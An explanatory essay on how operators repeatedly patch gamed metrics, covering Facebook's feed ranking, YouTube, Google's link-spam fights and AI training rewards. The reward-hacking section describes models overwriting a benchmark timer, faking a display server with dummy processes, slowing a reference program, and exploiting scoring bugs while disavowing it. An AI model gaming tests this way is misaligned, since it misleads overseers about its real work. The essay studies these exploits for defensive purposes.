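# Case histories of repeatedly patched metrics, from search ranking to AI training rewards

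## What counts as a patch, a round and convergence

Many organisations use a metric to decide rankings, payments or training rewards. A social network orders posts by how often people click on them, and an AI developer rewards a model for the tests its code passes. Whoever gains from a higher score looks for easy ways to raise it. The organisation then changes how it computes the metric, and the search starts again. This cycle occurs in web search, advertising, online games and AI training, and it is not yet clear whether it ever settles.

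In August 2014 Facebook began ranking links lower in its News Feed when readers clicked on them and came straight back. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) explained that a quick return suggested readers had not found what they wanted. Two years later, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix) reported that the change had helped but that Pages, the accounts of publishers and businesses, still relied on clickbait. Facebook then added a filter for phrases common in clickbait headlines.

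A *metric* is the measured score that a system optimises or pays for, and Facebook's included clicks. The *target* is what the operator wants and the metric measures imperfectly, in this case posts that people are glad to have opened. The *optimiser* is whoever or whatever pushes the metric up, which means publishers in Facebook's case and ad fraudsters, game players, a search algorithm or an AI model in training in others. An *exploit* is a way of raising the metric without serving the target, such as a headline that withholds the point of the story. A *patch* is a change to the metric, or to the system around it, meant to close an exploit. One exploit and one patch in response make a *round*. *Collateral damage* is the harm a patch does to honest work. For example, the trade publication Digiday pointed out that Facebook's first change might hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently,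 since their readers also come back quickly.

The underlying problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to 1975 and to central banks that had adopted monetary metrics as targets, after which the link between those metrics and inflation mostly broke down. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Its "target" is the metric in the vocabulary above.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. Selecting the highest scores also selects for measurement error, which no inexact metric can avoid. Extreme scores may arise in conditions where the old link between metric and target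 no longer holds. The operator's own intervention can break the link. Other people, with other goals, can also game the metric on purpose, as in the possibly apocryphal story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the target, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

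### Kinds of patch

Operators have five basic moves, and they often combine them.

| Kind of patch | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight an input | Changes how much a measurement counts | A feed gives less credit for a click when the reader comes straight back |
| Add a detector | Recognises a known exploit and penalises or filters it | A classifier demotes headlines with stock clickbait phrases |
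| Remove an input | Stops counting a measurement | A search engine ignores all links in blog comments |
| Isolate the measurement | Moves the scoring out of the optimiser's reach | A timer runs in a separate process from the code it times |
| Replace the metric | Scores something else | A feed ranks posts by survey answers instead of clicks |

More than one of these kinds of patch may fix the same exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a test in which AI models write fast code for graphics processors. The test measured speed with a timer function that the submitted code could overwrite, so a submission that made the timer always return zero got credit for an infinite speed-up. The operator can add a check that the timer is intact, which is a *detector patch*, or move the timer into a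 process that the submission cannot modify. The second fix is a *structural patch*, one that removes the access or the incentive an exploit depends on.

Removing an input is also a structural patch, because nobody gains by faking a measurement that no longer counts. Reweighting only reduces the reward for an exploit such as clickbait, which may still be worthwhile. Replacing the metric removes the reward for the old exploits, but the operator doesn't yet know the new metric's weak points.

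Detectors tend to lead to long cycles of patching, because each one catches only the exploits it was built to detect. In another task that Zhong and colleagues examined, an AI agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed without doing so by installing empty software packages under the right names, running a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Checking that the command is genuine stops only the last of these. Structural patches have drawbacks too. On KernelBench, one form of process isolation broke some legitimate submissions.

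### Where an AI model's score comes from

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score is called the reward. Training uses only this score, not the target itself, so it also strengthens behaviour that scores well for a bad reason.

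For qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful, developers train a second model to predict human judgement and use its predictions as the reward. Like anything that learns from examples, this *reward model* can learn the wrong patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers happen to be long. The reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher, and training on its scores produces longer answers that are no better. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a real case in which an OpenAI reward model scored outputs higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on it learned to mention them.

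In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a *verifier*, a program such as a test suite that decides whether an AI's work earns reward or credit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method, called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. But the reward depends only on what the verifier checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a deliberately crude example. The prompt gives a rule that turns each digit into a pair of digits, and the model must convert six digits into a string of twelve. The verifier checks only the last pair. A response with ten arbitrary ones and twos followed by the right last pair earns the same reward as a correct response, so the reward cannot steer the model towards the correct one.

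A language model can also do the checking, by marking answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a cheap grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with a much more expensive one that agreed 92% of the time. The model in training exploited the better grader less, but did not stop. Throughout training, it newly gained credit for some criteria that the panel would not have credited.

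*Reward hacking* is when an AI earns reward or test credit without doing the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, describes systems that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The same systems disavowed such strategies when asked.

An incomplete metric is not always hackable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Formally, there are two policies (ways of behaving) π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores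 higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing. Such safe omissions are rare when the range of possible behaviour is wide.

### People and models as optimisers

Publishers write clickbait because it makes money. Human optimisers spend time and money on an exploit, and they risk a ban, a lawsuit or, for fraud, prison. An operator can succeed against them with a poor metric, as long as the effort, expense and risk of exploiting it outweigh the gain.

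A model in training faces no such deterrents. It would generate its attempts anyway, no court can fine it, and the next update can reinforce an exploit that it found only once, by luck. Instructions are a weak substitute for penalties. In one test cited by MIRI, the rate of reward hacking was 80% under the original prompt and 95% under a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. The rise may be noise, but the results show no sign that the instruction deterred hacking.

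In other respects the AI developer is better placed than the ad network or the game company, because it owns the optimiser and can read its transcripts, halt it, or go back to an earlier copy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, add that a reward model's workings are open to inspection in a way that human contracts are not, so a developer could estimate before deployment which qualities the model will neglect. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation tend to be capable of the same tricks, so a developer can look for loopholes using one model as a fair stand-in for another, whereas an ad network has no copy of the fraudster to test.

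Wang and Huang argue that "discover, patch, repeat" only treats symptoms. In their view, any evaluation leaves out some of the work's qualities, so an optimised agent will put too little effort into those. They therefore call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They prove that some loss always remains under these assumptions, but the proof sets no minimum on its size, so a cycle of patches could still settle at a loss too small for anyone to mind.

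### Three meanings of convergence

People who say that a patching cycle has converged may mean that no exploits remain. They may mean that exploits persist at a stable rate, which the operator tolerates because the engineering work or collateral damage of another patch would outweigh the harm from the exploits. Or they may mean only that nobody is finding new exploits. That last condition is not enough to call a cycle settled, because undiscovered exploits may remain.

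When reports of exploits stop coming in, an operator can't tell from that alone whether the metric has no exploits. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a metric with no new reported exploits can differ from one with no exploits. In their procedure, one AI model attacks a verifier, another patches it, and the cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times within an iteration. The task then counts as robust against that attacker. In one version, the attacker could not read the verifier's code and the patches for different KernelBench tasks stayed separate. That version reached "robust" at the second iteration.

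The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, try exploits from public reports against the patched verifier. Its *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate exploit attempts that a verifier wrongly accepts, was 52%, down from 62% before any patching. Claude Opus 4.7, attacking without hints, succeeded 61% of the time, the same as before any patching. These percentages are rough because they come from a single task, with 49 unhinted attacks per model, but they are far from zero.

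An attacker's knowledge can matter as much as its capability. On another KernelBench task, the score was the ratio of a reference program's running time to the submission's. An attacker that could read the verifier's code saw that it could slow the reference down instead of speeding up its own program, and reported a 93,862-fold speed-up. No attacker found this trick in 49 attempts on the same task without access to the code. When the optimisers are human, exploits may also go unreported because a fraudster who has found one that works has good reason to keep it secret.

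### Counting rounds

The number of rounds in a cycle is hard to establish because the operator decides which changes to publish. Google announces broad changes to its search ranking several times a year but not smaller ones, which it says are not widely noticeable. *Why Google Announces Some Search Updates But Not All* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that Google gave much the same reason again in August 2026. The number of unannounced changes is large. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* counts 4,781 launches in 2023, but does not separate responses to spam from ordinary improvements.

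Announced changes are also awkward units for counting patches. The March 2024 core update changed multiple core systems and came out alongside new spam policies (Google, 2024). At Facebook, Fortune (2016) lists several other ranking changes between the two clickbait patches, including one that took account of how long people spent reading articles inside the feed. Classifying that change as a move against clickbait or a general improvement is a matter of judgement.

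Exploits that nobody detects are not counted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST likewise presents its figures on cheating by AI agents as what its tool detected, noting that the tool may have missed some cases.

Software security has a similar counting problem and a written rule for it. The CVE Program assigns standard identifiers to publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) call for separate identifiers when flaws can be fixed independently, and a single identifier when that is uncertain. The unit counted is the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining weakness may get a new identifier or keep the old one.

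The case histories that follow use an adapted version. A round is one publicly documented exploit and the operator's patch for it, dated by the patch. Two exploits count separately if patching one would leave the other open, and in case of doubt they count as one. A bundled update counts once unless the operator names separate exploits that it closes. If an exploit survives its patch or returns in altered form, the next patch against it starts a new round, because the case histories examine whether exploits survive patching. Exploits that were never patched and changes not prompted by a known exploit do not count as rounds.

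The Facebook example counts as two rounds under this rule. The changes between those rounds count only if Facebook tied them to a particular exploit. All the totals are minimums because they leave out secret patches and undetected exploits.

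## Facebook's feed ranking from clickbait filters to interaction points

Facebook's clickbait patches of 2014 and 2016 were part of a long series of changes to its News Feed, including an earlier one that had made clicks count for more in the ranking. In December 2013, as Facebook explained in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (2013), it began paying closer attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones. Its surveys had shown that people on average preferred good articles to the latest meme. Eight months later, in the first clickbait patch, Facebook began demoting publishers who won those clicks with empty headlines.

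### Clickbait and engagement bait

Publishers could collect likes as easily as clicks. In April 2014, Owens and Turitzin's *Cleaning Up News Feed Spam* announced a patch against "like-baiting", which means asking readers to like, comment on or share a post. In Facebook's surveys, readers rated such posts 15% less relevant on average than other posts with similar numbers of likes, comments and shares. Because the posts compared score about the same on the metric, this result measures the gap between metric and target unusually directly.

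The update also covered Pages that repeatedly uploaded the same photos and videos, and links that promised a photo album but opened a page of ads. In early tests, people hid 10% fewer stories from Pages after the change against repeated content. After the change against deceptive links, they clicked 5% more often on links to other sites. The company took the extra clicks as a sign of trust, although clickbait also increases clicks.

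The August 2014 patch also checked more than whether readers quickly returned to Facebook. El-Arini and Tang write that Facebook compared the number of people who clicked on a link with the number who discussed it or shared it with friends. Many clicks and little discussion suggested a disappointing article. Both measurements required some readers to click first, and the second gave publishers another reason to solicit likes.

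The 2016 phrase filter could judge the headline itself, but it penalised only Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and it treated withholding information and exaggerating it as one fault. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook would also judge individual posts and look for the two faults separately. By then, staff had categorised hundreds of thousands of headlines, up from tens of thousands the year before. A list of English phrases could not catch clickbait in Hindi or Russian, and Facebook did not extend the demotions to those languages until July 2018, almost two years after the first filter. Facebook did not say in any of the three clickbait announcements how much clickbait fell.

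Some patches targeted accounts instead of wording. Fortune (2017) reported that in June 2017 Facebook limited the reach of a "tiny group" of people who shared vast amounts of low-quality posts every day.

Facebook acted against like-baiting again in December 2017. In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Silverman and Huang (2017) described a machine-learning model, built from hundreds of thousands of categorised posts, that detected posts such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Pages that repeatedly used such bait would lose more reach. Facebook exempted requests for help or advice, such as a report of a missing child. It extended the demotion to comments in November 2018 and to speech in videos in January 2019, but did not say whether the bait had moved to comments and videos in response to the 2017 demotion or had been there all along.

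The counting rule set out earlier gives ten rounds in less than five years, with new languages treated as part of an existing patch. Three rounds targeted clickbait, four targeted engagement bait, and one each targeted repeated uploads, deceptive links and mass sharing of low-quality posts. Most of the patches were detectors, and the reward for engagement stayed in place throughout.

### Points for meaningful interactions

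In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt the metric around that reward. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and relatives, and would show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would be good for users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

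Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021 showed that the company also had a commercial reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article of that September, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The change does not count as a round because it responded to falling engagement rather than a known exploit, but it created the conditions for most of the rounds that followed.

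Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text, earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, defines significant as having at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

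Staff set these weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what kept them posting, and these sometimes conflicted. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could earn as many points as a significant comment.

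Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, pointed out that the document describing the surveys does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests before launch, and that MSI was not a "sea change" because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

The new metric helped Facebook's business at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz quotes an internal note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the figures that rose, so the two accounts may refer to different measures.

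The gains did not occur everywhere, and they did not last. By April 2018 Facebook had found that optimising for MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

### How publishers and parties adapted

Publishers could work out the incentives without seeing the formula. In January 2018 the University of Notre Dame was already advising its page managers that reactions would count for more than likes, comments for more than reactions, and long comments for more than short ones.

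That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that nearly every white person had supposedly made. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. News videos, and articles on self-care or animals, had trouble getting noticed. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

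BuzzFeed had a stake in the issue, since it lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, according to the data firm Comscore. But Facebook's own analysis supported part of the complaint. In a November 2018 memo quoted by Metz, a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that a check of 13 other publishers and domains found the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The finding is a correlation, since a provocative story can attract both clicks and hostile comments, but it still meant that a publisher could profit from making readers angry.

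Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new algorithm for a change in its posts, which the team estimated had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, and nobody appears to have checked the Polish figure against the posts.

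The outside evidence is weaker than it looks. Hagey and Horwitz cite the digital-risk firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in 15 months. That period began with the Catalan independence crisis of autumn 2017, before MSI existed, so the figure can't separate the effect of the crisis from that of MSI. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen after the change and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal in response that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before social media, and that a ranking change was not their source.

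### Demotions and scores without a ceiling

While MSI was raising the scores of provocative posts, other teams at Facebook were trying to lower them. One method was to cut a post's ranking score, for example by half, if software classified the post as harmful.

Halving a post's score moves it below a rival only if its score was less than twice the rival's. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving worked on most of the posts Facebook applied it to. But *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that in 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a billion leaves half a billion, which is still higher than any ordinary post's score. Facebook would have had to halve it 22 times to bring it below 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions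 not working."

The penalty could therefore have no effect even when the detector was right about a post, and this happened with the posts the feed was promoting most. Either a ceiling on scores or a rule placing flagged posts below unflagged ones would have fixed this. Facebook eventually limited one source of very high scores. To encourage live video, it had given the format a weight that could reach 600, and staff found that this had helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60.

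Demotion did have an effect in more ordinary cases. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*, a study from outside the company, examined groups and websites that repeatedly shared misinformation. Their engagement per post or article fell significantly after they published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false.

### The angry reaction

Facebook had counted each reaction emoji as five likes since 2017, before MSI. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and so showed a stronger response. The weight was the same whether people enjoyed a post or hated it. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to press "angry" to show dislike, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often.

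Staff had suspected early on that the weighting would favour controversy. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That April the company introduced a demotion for posts with an unusually large share of angry reactions, but Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents where it was used or what effect it had. Later that year staff proposed weighting emotions differently. Managers stopped the worldwide version at the last minute, preferring not to distinguish between emotions.

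The weights, with a like worth 1, moved as follows.

| Date | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Staff considered public relations as well as evidence about harm when choosing the last weight for the angry reaction. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which they weighed 0 against 0.5 and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. In the same set of changes, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed.

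Suppose one post gets 200 likes and another gets 40 angry reactions and 20 significant comments, all from equally close friends. The real feed ranks posts by predicted interactions, so the example assumes that the predictions are exact. At the early 2018 weights, the first post scores 200 points and the second scores 800, with 40 × 5 = 200 from the reactions and 20 × 30 = 600 from the comments. With the angry weight at zero and everything else unchanged, the second post still scores 600, three times as much as the first. The comments earn full points even if all of them are insults, and seven would be enough to outscore 200 likes.

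The patch can change the order of the posts when some of the engagement comes from strangers. Suppose friends, counted at full value, gave the 200 likes, while strangers supplied all the reactions and comments on the other post. With the 0.3 multiplier for strangers, the second post scores 240 points before the patch and 180 after it, so the patch moves it just below the first.

After the change, company data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects. Facebook introduced the angry reaction's new weight together with the other changes, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from that weight alone.

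Reason (2021) objected to the attention given to anger, because "love" had carried the same weight and was far more common. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of all the points from likes, "love" and "angry" together. That small share helps explain why removing their points did not reduce activity. Angry reactions may still have been harmful, since they clustered on the problematic posts and could determine how widely those posts spread. Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand what creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

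### Predicted reshares and the fixes Facebook refused

Reshares were a larger problem than emojis. Facebook researchers had written in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Part of the metric, which staff called downstream MSI, rewarded a post for the comments and shares it was likely to collect as users passed it on. A post could therefore rank highly in someone's feed because strangers further along the chain were likely to comment on it or share it.

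Early tests showed that reducing this component for posts about civic affairs and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. This structural patch depended on software to recognise posts about politics or health. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook post from the Haugen documents, reports that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence, so the old incentive still applied to them. The post describes a planned month-long test of three options in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One option was to remove the component for all content. Another was to reduce the distribution of posts that had already passed through two or more reshares, which Facebook had previously done in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

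In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a broader version to Zuckerberg. By her account of the meeting, he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz report that he also resisted some of the other proposals because he worried that people would use Facebook less.

Making launch depend on MSI was an awkward way to judge a patch to MSI itself. If angry arguments produce a large share of the comments and reshares, any change that discourages those arguments will lower the score, whether or not users are better off. The most effective repairs were therefore the most likely to fail that test. Facebook had other evidence to weigh, including user surveys, and lower engagement can also mean that a patch has buried posts people wanted to see. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of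 engineering, said that any optimisation will be exploited in some ways and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

### Political content, 2021 to 2025

Facebook later adopted something close to the fix it had refused, but only for politics. In February 2021, after users complained of too much politics, it began testing feeds with less of it on a small percentage of people in four countries (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). In August 2021 it began giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to react badly to it. It applied the reduced weight on comments and shares worldwide in July 2022. People surveyed during the tests said they saw less content that they did not find valuable. Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages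 of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits.

Outsiders have measured these changes better than any other part of Facebook's history. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. It compares these with 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League. If people had simply been using Facebook less, reactions to both groups should have fallen.

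Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the news organisations had not cut back on posting, while reactions to the other pages rose. The steepest drops came close to announced changes. Average reactions per news post fell from 1,793 to 1,185 around April 2022, and from 845 to 520 around June 2023. The decline was much larger than anything the researchers found after the 2018 move to MSI.

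As a side effect, the change sharply reduced reactions to news publishers' posts. Low-quality outlets lost the most because they had started with more, but good outlets also declined, until all of them drew similarly few. Facebook had warned in 2021 that the change would affect public affairs content in general and that publishers might lose traffic. By its own figures, political content made up only about 3% of what people saw.

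In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed course. Under the policy set out in *Our Approach to Political Content*, it now treats politics more like any other subject and recommends political posts from accounts that people do not follow. Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions per news post then rose from 633 to 1,193, and that low- and medium-quality outlets gained but the best ones did not.

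The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. The researchers estimate that the turning point came on 9 December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, but their margin of error includes the announcement date. Donald Trump's election win and return to office may account for part of the rise. The study counts reactions, not views, and covers only large American publishers. It measures how visible news was, not whether users were better informed or more satisfied.

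It is also unclear how much of the earlier patch Meta removed. Iyer, a former Meta researcher, asked in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (January 2025) whether the company would also restore the rewards for comments and shares on sensitive subjects. Meta's published policy does not settle this. Meta could be showing more political posts under the survey-based ranking of previous years, or it could again be rewarding posts that draw angry comments.

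### YouTube's change from views to watch time

Most of Facebook's patches after 2018 changed the weights in a metric that still counted interactions. The company went further with political content in April 2023, when it began giving more weight to surveys asking whether posts were informative or worth people's time.

YouTube had made a more complete change in 2012. Its recommendations had favoured videos with many views, and a view counted even if the person stopped watching after a few seconds, so a misleading title or thumbnail was enough for a video to succeed. That year YouTube rebuilt its recommendations, and then its search results, around watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. A video that viewers quickly abandoned now received little credit, and YouTube did not have to identify the misleading title first. Facebook's 2014 time-away signal was based on a similar idea,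 but it only corrected a ranking that continued to reward clicks.

The new metric also had a weakness, because creators could gain minutes by padding their videos. Long videos do not prove that they did, because for years YouTube allowed advertising breaks only in videos of at least ten minutes, which gave creators a separate reason to reach that length.

People can also regret videos they watched for a long time. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it treats time spent on highly rated videos as more valuable. Most viewings never get a rating, so a model trained on the survey answers predicts the rest. Creators then compete for high predicted ratings, which are harder to fake than clicks but still reward whatever pleases people at the time. AI developers met the same problem when they trained chatbots on user approval.

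## Google Search against link and content spam

Google was patching its search ranking years before Facebook took on clickbait. Its original metric counted links between websites rather than readers' clicks. Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) explains that links help the company judge which pages are reputable and important, and therefore more likely to be relevant. Google wants to list useful pages, and a link is evidence that somebody found a page useful, but spammers can create links to make their own pages look useful.

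### How links became worth buying

PageRank, the method behind Google's early rankings, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that many others recommend. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. In the standard form, the score of a page p is

score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/links(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum covers every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links on q. The computer starts by giving every page the same score and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

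A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, while the average page scores 1/N. Suppose a shop owner creates a link farm, a network of 100 such pages that each have a single link, to the shop. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15/N = 0.1275/N, so the shop scores 12.9/N, almost 13 times the average, without any real recommendations.

A link from a respected page is worth far more. If a page scores 100/N and has ten links, each link passes on 8.5/N, as much as 67 farm pages do, so owners of respected sites had something to sell. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) explains that search engines also treat the wording of a link as a description of the page it points to. Whoever controls the links can therefore choose which searches they help with.

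Google has since added many other signals and keeps the weights secret, so the sums above illustrate the incentive, not today's prices. The incentive still exists, and *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) calls link spam probably the most common forbidden tactic in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of raising pages in search results.

The easiest links for spammers to get were those they could write on other people's sites, above all in blog comments. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and the blog software company Six Apart announced support for "nofollow" (Hicks, 2005, *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*). This structural patch was a tag in a link's code marking it as one that search engines should give no credit. Cutts and Shellen, the Google employees who presented it, said most bloggers would not have to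 do anything, because blog software could add the tag to every link in a comment.

The nofollow tag protected the ranking from tagged links but did not stop spam comments. The day before the announcement, Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, reported the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of hitting an undefended site, though Willison was more optimistic. Pilgrim turned out to be right. In 2019, Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* judged that the tag had not prevented comment spam, even on Google's own blog for website owners. Posting a comment by machine costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of an untagged link was reason enough to keep trying.

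### Penguin and sabotage by bad links

On 24 April 2012 Google launched Penguin, a patch that detected "webspam" and demoted the sites using it. *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) gave two examples of pages Penguin would catch, one stuffed with keywords and one of garbled text with links unrelated to the words around them. Google expected an ordinary user to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, because some languages had more spam. These figures estimate the share of queries that changed noticeably, not the amount of spam removed.

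Google refreshed Penguin's data twice that year. Search Engine Journal's *Google Algorithm Updates & Changes* reports that the refreshes affected less than 0.1% of English searches on 26 May and 0.3% on 5 October. After the first refresh, some sites that had cleaned up their links recovered, while others lost rank for the first time.

After Penguin, bad links could lower a site's ranking instead of just wasting the money spent on them. But site owners can't control who links to them, so a company could now hurt a competitor by buying bad links to the competitor's site, a tactic known as negative SEO.

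An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a bad link costs $1, Google detects nine out of ten, and each one it misses brings the site $20 of business. If Google just ignores the links it detects, a site owner who buys 100 links spends $100 and earns $200. If Google also imposes a penalty that costs the site $5 per detected link, the same purchase loses $350, and a sensible owner stops buying. But a rival can spend $100 to point the links at that owner's site, which then loses $450 to penalties and gains $200 from the links Google missed, for a net loss of $250. The penalty deters cheating only if nobody but the site's owner could have placed the links.

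On 16 October 2012 Google released its Disavow Links tool, which let site owners list links they wanted Google to ignore. The tool's description, as reported in The Next Web's *Google's Disavow Links tool lets site masters ask to exclude low-quality links* (2012), mentioned harm from "low-quality links you do not control", which would include links placed as sabotage. But *Google's Issues 'Disavow Links Tool' To Take Down Spammy Links* (Berkens, 2012) quotes Google as saying the tool was mainly for owners who had hired a bad optimiser or made mistakes in building links themselves. Google also told owners who had received no warning about unnatural links that they generally didn't need to worry. It is unclear how often sabotage worked.

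The tool also made more work for honest site owners. SEO Book's *Google Disavow Tool* complained that they had to guess which links Google disliked, using incomplete lists, and that submitting a list could look like a confession. Some owners had bad links only because junk sites had copied their text and linked back. It asked why Google didn't simply discount the links it already considered bad.

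In September 2016 Google did roughly that. Illyes, of Google's search ranking team, announced that Penguin would now devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site. It would also run continuously, so owners who cleaned up would no longer have to wait for the next refresh. He said these changes were among the top requests from website owners, and he did not mention sabotage. The move from penalty to disavowal to discounting makes sense as a response to sabotage, but Google's stated reasons were broader.

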